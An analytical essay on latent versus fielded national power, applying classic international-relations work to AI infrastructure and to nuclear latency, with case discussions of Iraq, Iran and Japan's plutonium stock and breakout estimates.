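# Latent and fielded AI power in judging the balance between states

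## What is the difference between latent and fielded power?

Analysts can measure a state's power by counting the forces it has ready for use, such as army divisions and warships, or the resources from which it could build more, such as factories, money and people. The two measures usually agree, because rich and populous states tend to keep strong armed forces, but they can rank states differently. By 1987 Japan's gross national product, the value of everything its economy produced in a year, was probably larger than the Soviet Union's. The Soviet Union still had one of the world's two dominant militaries, while Japan had a small one and relied on the United States for its security. John Mearsheimer (2001) uses this case in *Wealth and Power*, a chapter of *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, to show that not every wealthy state is a great power.

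Latent power means the resources a state could use to build a capability it does not yet have in use. Fielded power means capability the state has deployed and can use now. The distinction comes from the study of armies, but it also applies to artificial intelligence (AI). Capable AI systems at work in a state's economy and armed forces are fielded power, while the electricity, chips, data centers and engineers it could use to build such systems are latent power. Anyone who compares the United States with China has to decide which kind of power to count and has to know how long it takes to turn latent power into fielded power.

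### Why Mearsheimer counts armies

Mearsheimer defines latent power as a state's wealth and population, and military power as mainly its army and the air and naval forces that support it. He bases the balance of power on military power because force is the last resort in international politics, and a state can use only the forces it has. He cites the alliances of the early Cold War as evidence. The United States was far wealthier than the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1955, yet Britain, France, Italy, West Germany and Japan all sided with the Americans. If they had been balancing against wealth, they should have sided with the Soviet Union. These governments also had ideological reasons to fear Moscow, which weakens the evidence a little, but it still fits the view that states respond first to the forces already in place.

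Mearsheimer gives several reasons why a state's military power may not match its wealth. Some states convert little of their wealth into military power. Britain held close to 70 percent of the industrial might of the European great powers between 1840 and 1860, but no coalition formed against it, because it spent a smaller share of its wealth on defense than any rival and saw no use in a large army that would have to cross the Channel. Much of its defense spending went to the navy, which could protect trade but could not conquer territory on the continent. Other states spend heavily but inefficiently. In 1942 Germany controlled more than three times the economic resources of the Soviet Union and devoted a slightly larger share of national income to the war, but it built 9,200 tanks to the Soviet Union's 24,446. Mearsheimer attributes most of this difference to Soviet planners having organized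 their economy for mass production, which German planners had not done.

He does not dismiss latent power. In 2001 he described the Chinese military as still relatively weak and warned that a wealthy China could readily become a military superpower. Jennifer Lind's *Back to Bipolarity* (2024) provides figures for judging that warning. It finds that the middle half of great powers between 1820 and 1990 spent between 23 and 105 percent as much on their militaries as the leading state of their time. China now spends 32 percent as much as the United States, which is within that range. Japan spent only 6 percent in 1980, although its economic score was about double that of the typical great power, and Germany has also stayed below the military threshold. Wealth indicated what these states could do but was a poor guide to what they would do, since an analyst who relied on it would have been right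 to expect a Chinese build-up and wrong to expect a Japanese or German one.

Lind takes scholars' existing lists of great powers as given and asks which statistics reproduce them. The scholars who drew up those lists were already looking at armies, so military spending unsurprisingly separates the great powers from the rest. Her figures therefore do not show whether the military measure is the right one.

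Even a state with more fielded power can lose. Napoleon's invasion force in 1812 outnumbered the Russian front-line armies by 449,000 to 211,000, but the campaign destroyed the French army. Mearsheimer separates power from success because if power meant winning, nobody could measure it until the war was over.

### Time, conversion and cost

Mearsheimer treats latent and military power as two kinds of power, but Klaus Knorr's encyclopedia article *Military Power Potential* (1968) treats them as parts of one quantity. Knorr defines a nation's military power as its forces ready for immediate use plus its ability to produce more. The second part depends on time, because resources add to a state's forces only to the extent that it has the opportunity to mobilize them. Germany's output of combat munitions in 1939 was only 20 percent of its 1944 output, and the increase could matter only because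 the war lasted long enough.

Knorr expected nuclear weapons to change which kinds of latent power mattered. "War potential", in the older usage, meant what a state could mobilize once fighting had begun. He thought it would lose most of its significance between nuclear powers, because the decisive blows of an all-out war would fall within days. The broader "power potential", the ability to produce forces in peace or war, kept its significance because an arms race can go on for years. The same steelworks or laboratory could therefore matter a great deal in an arms race and very little in an all-out nuclear war. Resources can be turned into forces faster, and so are more useful in a crisis, when they are already close to the form the military needs and when workers and plants can switch easily.

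Knorr also names two factors that a count of factories leaves out: a society's willingness to give up other goods for military ones, and the competence of the organizations that convert latent power into fielded power. He concedes that neither is easy to measure.

*Measuring national power in the postindustrial age* (Tellis, Bially and colleagues, 2000), a study by the research institute RAND for the US Army, tries to trace how national resources become military power. It starts with technology, enterprise, people, capital and raw materials, which it calls latent power. Government and society turn some of these into budgets, recruits, bases and an arms industry for the military. The military then has to convert those into a force that can fight. How well it does so depends on its strategy, its relations with the civilian leadership, its contacts with foreign militaries, its doctrine and training,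 and its capacity to innovate. Even a generous budget can go to waste if the doctrine is wrong. The study was prompted in part by the Soviet Union and Iraq, which had ranked as significant powers on some aggregate indicators before the Soviet Union collapsed and Iraq proved ineffectual in war.

Two features of the RAND scheme also apply to AI. First, conversion happens in stages, and each stage uses what the previous one produced. Second, Tellis and colleagues do not weight their variables or compute a single score, because they hold that an analyst has to make that judgment for each country. The same caution applies to any formula for latent power, including the one below.

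The political scientist Michael Beckley, whose argument Lind sets out, proposes a different correction. He objects to gross measures such as total output because they ignore costs. A populous country may produce a vast amount but use most of it to feed, govern and police its own people, leaving little for competition abroad. Beckley argues that net resources are what matter, and estimates them roughly by multiplying gross domestic product (GDP) by GDP per person. If two countries have the same GDP but one has four times the population, the more populous one scores a quarter as high. In 2023 China's GDP, adjusted for local prices, was 130 percent of the American figure, but its score on Beckley's measure was 36 percent of the American score.

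Lind accepts the multiplied measure but not the conclusion that China lags too far behind to compete, since the median great power since 1820 scored only 15 percent as high as the leader. She also thinks GDP per person is misleading by itself, because a national average hides the best sectors of an uneven economy. Soviet GDP per person never rose above 37 percent of the American level, yet the Soviet Union built world-class nuclear and space technology. Both points seem right for AI. A government can concentrate chips and engineers in a few projects, so the average is a poor guide. But Beckley's subtraction still applies to each resource. Electricity that already heats homes and runs factories is not available to a data center, so the useful figure is how much a state can spare or add.

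### The layers of AI power

A modern AI model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Training is making a model by repeatedly adjusting those numbers to improve its outputs. Inference is running the finished model to do work, such as writing software or sorting satellite images. Both need computing power, or compute, which can be measured in chips, operations per second or the electrical power of the data centers that house the chips. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model, whether or not they trained it. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached at the time.

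Between raw resources and a working AI system lie several layers, each a stage that a state can be strong or weak in.

| Layer | What a state has in use there | What it is latent power for |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Power plants and grid lines with capacity to spare | Data centers |
| Chips | Fabs (factories that make semiconductor chips) and their output | Data centers |
| Data centers | Buildings full of powered, connected chips | Trained models, and the inference that runs them |
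| Trained models | Weights that the state or its firms hold | Deployed systems |
| Deployed systems | Models at work in firms, laboratories, ministries and armed forces | Economic and military results |

Skilled people and money enter at every layer. Who holds how much of each is a matter for separate measurement.

Whether a resource is latent or fielded depends on the layer being judged, which may explain many disagreements about who leads in AI. A finished data center is fielded as industry, since it is built and running, but latent as AI capability, since it does nothing for the state until a model runs on it. Similarly, a trained model is a finished product for the laboratory that made it but only potential for an army that has no secure computers to run it on and no officers who know how to use it. A claim that a state has "latent AI power" is therefore vague unless it specifies both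 the resource and the capability that the resource is supposed to become.

### How latent power becomes fielded power

Conversion time is the time from the decision to convert a latent resource until it yields fielded capability. Lead time is the time for a single item, such as from ordering a turbine or starting a factory until it works. A conversion usually includes several lead times, but it takes less than their sum if steps can overlap.

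Conversion loss is the part of a latent resource that never becomes usable capability. Analysts should distinguish between the two kinds of loss in the cases above. Japan's loss came from policy, and a different policy could have reduced it. Germany's loss in 1942 came from the way its industry worked, which no government can change quickly by decree.

A simple formula puts these quantities together:

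F(T) = F(0) + Σᵢ cᵢ × rᵢ × max(0, T − Lᵢ)

- F(T) is the fielded power a state will have T years from now, in some chosen unit, such as gigawatts of working data centers.
- F(0) is what it has in use today.
- The sign Σᵢ means a sum over the state's resources, numbered by i.
- rᵢ is the yearly output of resource i, in the same unit.
- Lᵢ is the lead time in years before that output starts to arrive. Where a resource has to pass through several layers, Lᵢ has to cover the whole conversion time.
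- cᵢ is the share that survives conversion, between 0 and 1, so that 1 − cᵢ is the conversion loss.

The term max(0, T − Lᵢ) equals zero until the lead time has passed and then grows by one each year. A resource with a three-year lead time adds nothing at a two-year horizon and two years of output at a five-year horizon.

When T is zero, only F(0) remains, and the formula matches Mearsheimer's approach of counting what exists. As T grows, the yearly additions outweigh the starting stock, and the answer moves toward Knorr's. Suppose two states have equal lead times, but one has more in use today and its rival adds more each year, net of losses. The rival catches up after the lead time has passed, plus the number of years given by dividing today's gap by the difference in yearly additions. The rival leads from then on, so the choice between a latent and a fielded measure is largely a choice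 of time horizon.

The formula is crude. It holds yearly output constant, but German munitions output rose fivefold between 1939 and 1944. It adds resources together as if each could be used alone, but a data center needs both electricity and chips, so they belong in one term, with the scarcer one setting yearly output. It also ignores obsolescence, counting a chip installed in the first year the same in the tenth, when newer chips may do far more work with the same electricity. Measures of latent power become outdated too. Mearsheimer's index for the years up to 1960 used energy consumption and iron and steel production, but he dropped it for later decades because steel had become less important in the leading economies.

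The formula also does not account for attack. By late 1941 the Soviet Union had lost territory holding 42 percent of its electricity-generating capacity and 58 percent of its crude steel capacity, so a forecast based on its resources a year earlier would have been badly wrong about both. A rival can also respond without attacking, by starting its own build-up, and Mearsheimer lists the expectation of being matched as one reason rich states sometimes do not arm. The rival may respond well before any new capability arrives because, as Knorr points out, starting to mobilize shows a state's intentions and can work as a threat. At that point, the addition in the formula is still zero.

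## Do states gain anything from being able to build a nuclear weapon without building one?

Latent power can influence other states before it produces any weapons, and scholars have studied this effect closely in nuclear politics. A state has nuclear latency when it could build nuclear weapons but has not, and it is hedging when it deliberately keeps that option open. A government that hedges hopes its ability to build a bomb will make its rivals more cautious or its allies more protective.

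Analysts usually judge latency by whether a state has a working plant that enriches uranium or reprocesses reactor fuel. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs, and reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel. Either process can supply fissile material, the essential ingredient of a bomb and by far the hardest to obtain. A country with ordinary nuclear power stations but neither kind of plant does not count as latent.

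*Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) counts 32 states that have had such a capability at some time, including the ten that went on to build weapons. In *Influence Without Arms*, a 2024 talk on his book of the same name, Matthew Fuhrmann counts 33 states and about 250 sites, but says he cannot be certain he found every plant. Definitions affect the count more than missing plants do. Some older measures relied on general indicators such as steel output, electricity and trained physicists, and a few of those lists included well over 40 countries. Even a list of plants mixes very different capabilities, from a laboratory that separates traces of plutonium to a factory that could supply several bombs.

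Only five of the 32 states had purely civilian programs, although governments often say they want these plants for energy. Another 17 had a weapons program at some point but did not acquire nuclear weapons. Whitlark and Mehta's statistical analysis links latency to alliances, long-running rivalries and economic capacity, and generally not to energy needs. Latent states therefore tend to have security worries already, which makes it hard to tell what latency itself does for them.

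### How a missing weapon might deter

Jonathan Schell, a disarmament campaigner, made the strongest early case for relying on latent capacity in *The Abolition* (1984). He proposed "weaponless deterrence", in which the nuclear powers would dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them. He argued that any aggressor would still expect annihilation, though later, and that accidental war would be less likely because nobody would have a weapon ready to fire. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, objected that states would hurry to rearm for fear that a rival might do so first and exploit its brief superiority.

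Schell and Waltz argued about a world in which every state has given up its bombs. Fuhrmann's chapter *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) considers today's world, where nine states have nuclear weapons and others have only the means to make them. It describes three ways a state without a bomb might still deter adversaries.

In deterrence by proliferation, a state threatens to build nuclear weapons if others act against it. Building them would punish those others, since a new nuclear power limits what its rivals can do and adds to the risk of accidents. Gamal Abdel Nasser, Egypt's president, made such a threat in 1961 when he declared that Egypt would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. Allies can also use this threat against a state that protects them. In 1973, before Spain joined NATO, its government gave the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, a study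 indicating that it could build a bomb quickly.

In deterrence by delayed attack, a state threatens to build a bomb and then use it in the same conflict. Yugoslavia had reactors and a small reprocessing plant in 1977. That year General Ivan Kukoč, a senior Yugoslav commander, warned that the country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if attacked and that a world war would follow. Such a threat depends on a long conflict. Fuhrmann points out that even nuclear-armed states usually consider using their weapons only after other means have failed, which could leave a state without a bomb time to build one.

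Deterrence by doubt works when rivals cannot tell whether a state already has a weapon. In the early 1990s the CIA estimated that there was about an even chance that North Korea had one or two bombs. Fuhrmann (2025) writes in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* that this uncertainty may have influenced American officials when they considered attacking North Korea in 1994.

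| Mechanism | Punishment threatened | Delay | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation | The state acquires nuclear weapons | Certain | Easier to believe, but the punishment is milder, and rivals must expect the state to stay unarmed if they hold back |
| Delayed attack | The state builds a weapon and uses it | Certain | Harder to believe, because nuclear use would also cost the user dearly |
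| Doubt | The state uses a weapon it may already have | Uncertain | Harder to believe for the same reason, and rivals must remain unsure what the state has |

### What can go wrong

A simple inequality helps to organize the difficulties. It is a simplification of Fuhrmann's argument, which he makes in words. A rival holds back if

B < (p₁ − p₀) × dᵗ × C

- B is what the rival expects to gain by attacking, after the ordinary costs of fighting.
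- p₁ is the probability that it suffers the nuclear punishment if it attacks.
- p₀ is the probability that it suffers the same punishment if it does not attack.
- t is the delay in years before the punishment arrives.
- d is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which shrinks the weight of a cost for every year of delay.
- C is the cost of the punishment.

Delay weakens the threat in two ways. It shrinks dᵗ, because leaders care less about costs that may fall on their successors. This discounting matters more when the punishment is a rival's new arsenal than when it is a nuclear strike, which would be terrible even 18 months later. Delay also lowers p₁, because the attacker can use the time to stop the weapon through sanctions, inducements or bombing, or to win the war. Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in little more than a month in 1939. A bomb that is five years away does not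 protect a state from an enemy that needs four years to win. A leader who thinks of the target simply as a non-nuclear country may not consider the threat at all.

Carrying out the threat would be expensive and risky, which lowers p₁ further. The United States spent $5.5 trillion on its nuclear forces between 1940 and 1996. A small arsenal would cost far less, but building one would still risk sanctions and the loss of allies. The threat is also hard to make again once it has been carried out, because states rarely give up a bomb after they have it. South Africa is the only country to have dismantled weapons it built itself. Rivals therefore have little reason to believe that a state would build a bomb over a minor dispute.

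The worst outcome comes when p₀ is larger than p₁. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival thinks a state has a 10 percent chance of arming if left alone and a 60 percent chance if attacked. Attacking would then raise the chance that the state arms by 50 percentage points. Now suppose the rival believes that the state is racing for a bomb and has an 80 percent chance of getting it, which bombing its plants would reduce to 30 percent. The term in brackets becomes negative, and the nuclear program becomes a reason to attack. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps found 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered preventive attacks on nuclear plants. A rival can also respond by building its own bomb. Pakistan became more determined to do so once it believed India had introduced nuclear weapons to the region.

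### The conditions for success

Fuhrmann thinks latent deterrence can work if a state has an operating enrichment or reprocessing plant that its rivals know about, if its vital interests are at stake, and if it shows restraint. Restraint is essential to deterrence by proliferation and lowers the risk of attack in every case. But it weakens deterrence by doubt, because a state that convinces others its intentions are peaceful also convinces them that it has no bomb.

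A state that already has a large-scale centrifuge plant may be months from a bomb, but reaching that point has taken years. States have taken an average of about six years to show that they could enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and ten to produce significant quantities of fissile material. Of 18 countries that tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges, only seven succeeded, and those seven needed 15 years on average to reach a large-scale plant.

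These averages come mostly from countries working with less urgency and fewer resources than a great power could bring. The United States had made little progress on either process when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, but had a usable bomb less than four years later. Fuhrmann thinks a highly industrialized state might now do it in under a year if it made the bomb its top priority. He still requires the plant, because it also shows rivals that the state takes the option seriously. He compares Argentina and Belgium in the early 1980s. Either might have won a race to the bomb, but Argentina had an active program and worried its neighbors, while Belgium had closed its reprocessing plant in 1974 and apparently worried nobody. Rivals may not react to general industrial capacity until a government starts to convert it.

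The Falklands War of 1982 shows that the fear of nuclear proliferation may not stop a war when the stakes are high. American officials warned that a humiliating defeat by Britain would make an Argentine nuclear weapons capability almost certain. Britain retook the islands anyway, and the fear proved mistaken, since Argentina never built a bomb.

Fuhrmann calls a nuclear program unrestrained when leaders have decided to build the bomb, have made it a high national priority with broad domestic support, and do not intend to turn back. Any other program counts as restrained, even if the government is considering a bomb. States can signal restraint by accepting inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and by avoiding work that only a bomb would require, such as preparing a test site.

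### What the statistics show

Governments that could build a nuclear weapon often believe that this ability benefits them. Fuhrmann cites a secret 1978 Brazilian document which held that latency increased the country's bargaining power, and a 1987 Spanish newspaper report that officials in Spain saw their country's capacity as a deterrent against North African states. Such beliefs explain why states keep the option open, but they are much weaker evidence that rivals are deterred.

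To measure the effect on rivals, Fuhrmann compared how similarly pairs of rival states voted at the United Nations from 1946 to 2010, a standard indicator of shared foreign policy preferences. He examined how this similarity changed after one state in a pair acquired an enrichment or reprocessing capability. Using a method called difference-in-differences, he compared that change with the change over the same period in comparable pairs without a new capability. This removes the effect of fixed differences between the pairs, but not of every other event that might have changed their relations at the same time.

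When the newly latent state had a restrained program, the rivals' preferences moved 8 to 12 percent closer together for at least the first six years. When the program was unrestrained, they moved 10 to 32 percent further apart. Fuhrmann (2024) also tests for effects on fatal military disputes, international crises and American troop deployments in *Reaping Rewards*, the book's statistical chapter. Across the book, he reports that latent states with restrained programs faced fewer crises, that those allied with the United States eventually received more American troops, and that their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. Unrestrained programs deterred less reliably and brought arms races and a significant risk of preventive attack.

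Votes at the United Nations are an indirect measure of security, since a rival can vote with a state more often and still plan to attack it. It is also hard to sort programs into restrained and unrestrained. The theory depends on how rivals perceive a program, but Fuhrmann coded what the latent state was doing, and he acknowledges that officials in the same government can interpret a program differently. For this reason he treats the statistics as secondary to his 20 case studies.

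An earlier statistical study by Mehta and Whitlark was much more pessimistic, concluding that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They found no significant link between latency and being the target of a violent dispute, but found that latent states were more likely to face American sanctions. They expected latency to do Iran's economy and security more harm than good.

The two sets of results may be compatible. If restrained programs help and unrestrained ones hurt, an average over all latent states could show no deterrence. More than half of the states on Whitlark and Mehta's list had pursued weapons at some time, so the harmful cases would weigh heavily in that average. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on the distinction between restrained and unrestrained programs, which is the hardest to measure. Both sides agree that a plant alone does not make a state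 safer.

Latency may be more useful for bargaining with friends. In later research with Eleonora Mattiacci, Whitlark and Mehta found that the United States was more likely to offer cooperation to latent states whose programs were in the open. During the Cold War, West Germany used its latent capacity to bargain hard with Washington over what it would receive for forgoing the bomb. This leverage lasts only while the protector objects to proliferation, so an ally would lose it if an American president welcomed its bomb.

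### Can a state be too close to a bomb?

The political scientist Tristan Volpe argues that states can use this ability to win concessions, and that their leverage is greatest at some middle level of capability. A state that wants concessions needs others to believe both its threat to build a bomb if they refuse and its promise not to build one if they agree. Better technology makes the threat more believable but the promise less so. In Volpe's account, once a state can make fissile material and turn it into a weapon, others assume that it will arm whatever they do, and the signals that might persuade them otherwise become too burdensome to send.

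Fuhrmann replies that being closer to a weapon is generally better, provided the state can show restraint. He argues that even a state that already produces fissile material can show it by joining treaties, accepting inspections and visibly doing no weapons work. In his own analysis, he finds that laboratory-scale work helps a latent deterrent much less than a large plant does.

Volpe and Fuhrmann disagree partly because they study different uses of latency. Volpe focuses mainly on extracting concessions, which a state does by offering to stop its progress toward a bomb, while Fuhrmann focuses mainly on deterring attack. A threat of delayed nuclear retaliation needs little reassurance, because few governments fear a nuclear strike they have not provoked, so a shorter delay strengthens the threat. In the inequality, moving closer to a bomb raises p₁ in both uses, but it also raises p₀ when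 the threatened punishment is acquiring the bomb. Volpe's warning therefore applies most strongly to deterrence by proliferation and to any rival considering a preventive strike. Fuhrmann accepts that reassurance is necessary, so the remaining dispute is whether a hostile government will believe it from a state on the threshold of a bomb.

### Iraq, 1990 to 1991

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in a preventive attack in 1981, before Iraq tried to build a bomb in a hurry. Fuhrmann dates Iraq's determined effort to get a weapon to the decade after the attack. By 1990 Iraq had a substantial nuclear infrastructure but no bomb.

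Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990, and controlled the country within a week. Saddam Hussein then started a crash program that aimed to produce one crude nuclear device by April 1991, so the planned breakout time, measured to a first device, was about eight months. President George H. W. Bush demanded that Iraq withdraw, and an American-led coalition began bombing on January 17, 1991. The ground war started on February 24, and four days later Bush declared Kuwait liberated. Iraq had lost the war well before its deadline, and Fuhrmann doubts that it would have had a weapon even if the fighting had gone on for several more months.

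The program did worry the coalition's commanders. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who led its forces, feared that Iraq might already have a device and use it against his troops. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later described Saddam's nuclear drive as a specter hanging over the preparations for war. Fuhrmann uses the episode to illustrate deterrence by doubt, but it shows the limits of doubt at least as well, because the coalition attacked despite its commanders' fears.

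Iraq erred partly by provoking the war before it began its sprint for a bomb. The coalition took more than five months to assemble and start bombing, which was unusually long but still not enough time for Iraq to build a weapon. The defeat also ended Iraq's longer-term program, because intrusive inspections followed. Fuhrmann concludes that latency is useful against an invasion meant to overthrow a government, such as the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, only if the state is within days of a bomb.

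### Iran's threshold position

Iran was much closer to a bomb than Iraq had been and held that position for years. Iran took 21 years to develop a large-scale enrichment plant. There is strong evidence that it had a weapons program in the late 1980s and 1990s, while its intentions after 2003 are disputed. Former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani argued for hedging in 2005, saying that mastering the fuel cycle would make an attack on Iran foolhardy. Under a 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers, Iran accepted limits and inspections but kept some enrichment. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran moved steadily closer to a weapon.

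In April 2025 Fuhrmann judged that Iran was in a strong technical position but a weak political one. Some American and Israeli officials believed it was bent on building a bomb, which ruled out deterrence by proliferation and strengthened calls for a strike. He thought deterrence by delayed attack or by doubt could still work if Iran convinced its enemies that part of its program would survive a strike. He added that this might be easier than it seemed, because centrifuges and enriched uranium can be moved and hidden.

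Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites two months later, in June 2025, and a war followed in 2026. Rafsanjani's prediction had failed. The attacks fit Fuhrmann's warning about programs that rivals regard as unrestrained, but they count against some of his other arguments. He had written that rivals might decide not to attack a state with operating plants, since bombing could spread radioactive material and a mature program has many sites to hit. The strikes went ahead even though Iran's enrichment plants were running and one of them, Fordow, lay about 300 feet beneath a mountain.

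Supporters of hedging could answer that latency delayed the attack. The enrichment plant at Natanz became public in 2002, and Iran faced the threat of bombing for more than two decades before large-scale strikes came. But negotiations, sanctions and the 2015 agreement could also explain the delay, and this case alone is not enough to separate their effects. How long Iran would now need to build a bomb depends not only on the damage to buildings but also on any enriched uranium and centrifuges that remain, any sites its enemies have not found, and its scientists' knowledge. Fuhrmann expects a country with that knowledge to be able to rebuild within a few years. Any surviving capacity might still help Iran in a later crisis, but the threat of retaliation failed to prevent this attack.

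The outcome also changes what other governments can learn from Iran. Whitlark and Mehta wrote in 2019 that Iran had arguably suffered less for its nuclear path than Iraq and Syria, whose facilities Israel had bombed, and that this might encourage imitators. That comparison no longer holds. A government studying Iran could decide to stay further from the threshold, or to cross it quickly and in secret.

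In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (August 2026), Fuhrmann keeps his conditions unchanged and still names Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as particularly well placed. All three can make fissile material, and few observers suspect them of secretly racing for a bomb. They are also allies of the United States, and Fuhrmann regards the alliance system as a major reason why West Germany and Japan did not build nuclear weapons. Their security is therefore weak evidence that latency deters, because American protection could account for most of it.

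That protection may become less dependable. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, argues that the barriers to acquiring nuclear weapons remain high but are eroding as American influence declines and competition among the great powers grows (CNAS 2026). If allies lose confidence in Washington, more of them will have reason to hedge, but their starting points differ. South Korea has done only laboratory-scale work on enrichment and reprocessing, and Poland has no capability in either. Both would have to spend years building plants before they could credibly threaten to build a weapon, and during that time a rival would have reason to act against them at little risk to itself.

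## How close is Japan to a nuclear weapon, and what does the answer depend on?

Japan is already past the point where South Korea and Poland would have to start, because it can enrich uranium and owns tonnes of separated plutonium. Daniel Sneider adds in *How the War in Iran Reshapes South Korea and Japan's Nuclear Strategy* (Korea Economic Institute, 2026) that its satellite launchers and fighter aircraft could help it deliver a weapon. Yet published estimates of its breakout time range from days to five years, partly because they use different end points. Some are for a first device, others for a warhead small enough for a missile, and others for an arsenal that could survive an attack.

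### Forty-four tonnes of plutonium

The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026), a government advisory body, expected Japan's stock of separated plutonium to be about 44.4 tonnes on March 31, 2026, unchanged from a year earlier because the country had neither recovered nor used any in between. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), from Japan's Cabinet Office, gives the latest breakdown by location. It lists 9.9 tonnes in Japan at the end of 2025, with 21.7 in Britain and 12.8 in France, the two countries where Japanese utilities had sent used reactor fuel for reprocessing.

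The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons, counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity". James Acton's *Wagging the Plutonium Dog* (2015) explains this as roughly the amount at which inspectors can no longer rule out a nuclear explosive. Japan's total stock of 44,400 kilograms equals 5,550 significant quantities, and the plutonium held inside Japan equals about 1,240. In *Beijing sounds the alarm over Tokyo's nuclear potential* (1news.az), Dai Huaicheng, who heads the secretariat of a Chinese arms control association, draws on the same stock when he speaks of several thousand possible warheads.

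Neither quotient measures how many weapons Japan could build. The threshold is a benchmark for inspectors, and more than three quarters of the stock is in two foreign countries, which would have to hand it over and normally return it only as finished reactor fuel. Most of the plutonium in Japan is also in fuel, or in the mixed plutonium and uranium powder used to make fuel. Only about two thirds of this plutonium is fissile, so Sneider's description of the stock as "weapons-grade" is wrong, although Acton treats separated plutonium in general as usable in weapons. But a warhead requires much more than plutonium, and a count of significant quantities could be a count of warheads only if Japan could supply everything else on the same scale.

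New plutonium would come from the reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in the far north of Japan's main island. The plant is designed to recover roughly 8 tonnes a year, nearly as much as Japan now holds at home. Neither it nor Japan's only other reprocessing plant, at Tokai, is producing plutonium now, because Rokkasho is unfinished and Tokai is being decommissioned. According to the Atomic Energy Commission, Rokkasho's owner expects to finish construction in the fiscal year ending in March 2027 and to recover at most 0.6 tonnes the following year and 1.4 tonnes the year after. A second plant at Rokkasho, which would turn the plutonium into fuel, should start production in fiscal 2030.

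These dates are somewhat doubtful. In 2015 the owner of the Rokkasho reprocessing plant intended to open it in March 2016, and Acton expected Japan to be producing more plutonium than its reactors could burn within a decade. The plant did not open, and Japan's total stock fell from about 47 tonnes to 44.4. The delay hardly matters for a first weapon, because Japan already has far more separated plutonium than it would need. Rokkasho matters more for how large a later arsenal could become and for what Japan's neighbors suspect.

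### One capacity, several timelines

Experts and journalists most often say that Japan could build a nuclear weapon in six months. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2006) collected such estimates, including one expert's remark that most countries thought Japan could get a bomb in weeks or even days. The blogger searched for the origin of the six-month estimate with little success and found only one person who had offered any evidence for it.

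Other estimates have a clearer origin. Kerr's *Japan's Nuclear Options* (2007) quotes one from a 1999 US Defense Intelligence Agency primer on future threats. In 2006 the Japanese newspaper Sankei reported a much longer timeline, from a study that it said the government had commissioned. DefenceTalk relayed the details, including a cost of 200 to 300 billion yen and a need for hundreds of engineers. Arms Control Wonk's *How long would it take Japan?* (2006) noted that the government denied the study existed. Jennifer Kavanagh, an American military analyst, gave a third estimate in Defense Priorities' *Trump shock spurs Japan to think about the unthinkable* (2025). The most recent comes from Siegfried Hecker, a plutonium metallurgist and former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, in an interview with Sneider.

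| Estimate | End point | Time from the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, 1999, in Kerr | A nuclear warhead | Within a year |
| Study reported by Sankei, 2006, in DefenceTalk | Prototype of a small warhead | Three to five years |
| Kavanagh, 2025, in Defense Priorities | A device small enough to fit on a missile | Within a couple of years |
| Hecker, 2026, in Korea Economic Institute | A uranium weapon | Six months to a year |
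| Hecker, 2026, in Korea Economic Institute | A plutonium weapon | Up to two years |
| Sneider, 2026, in Korea Economic Institute | A survivable arsenal with submarine-launched missiles | Significantly longer, with no figure given |

The estimates differ even when they share an end point. The American agency and the Sankei study both refer to a warhead, but the study's shortest time is three times the agency's upper limit. The agency covered Germany and Japan in a single sentence, which suggests a rough judgment. The study, if it existed, at least counted money and people. Hecker has the strongest technical credentials of the group, but he gave his figures in an interview. Japan would probably need between several months and a few years to build a first weapon, and these estimates don't seem to support a narrower range.

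Hecker's two figures also show that the size of a stockpile is a poor guide to conversion time. Japan is famous for its plutonium, but he gives the plutonium route the longer time. Once a state has enough material for a first weapon, more material does not let it finish that weapon sooner, because the remaining steps determine how long it takes.

A first device would also deter attacks on Japan much less than an arsenal would. China can deliver nuclear weapons from land, sea and air, and North Korea has missiles that reach Japan. To deter them, Japan would need weapons that could survive a first strike and still reach their targets. That requires submarines and missiles as well as warheads, and each has its own lead time. Even if Japan could build a first device in six months, it could still be far from having a deterrent. Sankei drew a similar conclusion in 2006, when it wrote that Japan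 could not deter the North Korean threat immediately and on its own.

### Law, politics and the exposed interval

All these timelines start from a firm decision, which Japan would find hard to reach. The Atomic Energy Basic Act of 1955 limits nuclear energy to peaceful purposes. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research institute, also points to Japan's obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Additional Protocol it signed in 1998, which gave the IAEA wider inspection powers. In 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato announced three non-nuclear principles, under which Japan would not possess, produce or permit the introduction of nuclear weapons. Parliament adopted them as national policy in 1971, but successive governments refused to make them law, so a cabinet could alter them more easily than the other commitments.

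Albessard (2026), in *Japan and Nuclear Weapons*, a paper for the French institute Ifri, describes further technical and political obstacles. Japan has not fully mastered several of the technologies a weapon requires. The public opposes a weapons program, some of the people who would have to run it would be reluctant, and Japan would risk sanctions, diplomatic isolation and harm to its alliance with the United States.

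Rokkasho's history suggests that domestic resistance could cause real delay. In 1995, as Acton recounts, the governor of Aomori, the prefecture around the plant, kept a ship carrying nuclear waste from docking for a day until the national government renewed a promise not to leave the waste there permanently. In 2012, a government that wanted to phase out nuclear power had to keep the reprocessing program because local politicians threatened to send back the used fuel stored at Rokkasho. Similar opposition might also make it hard for a government to convert a civilian plant to military use.

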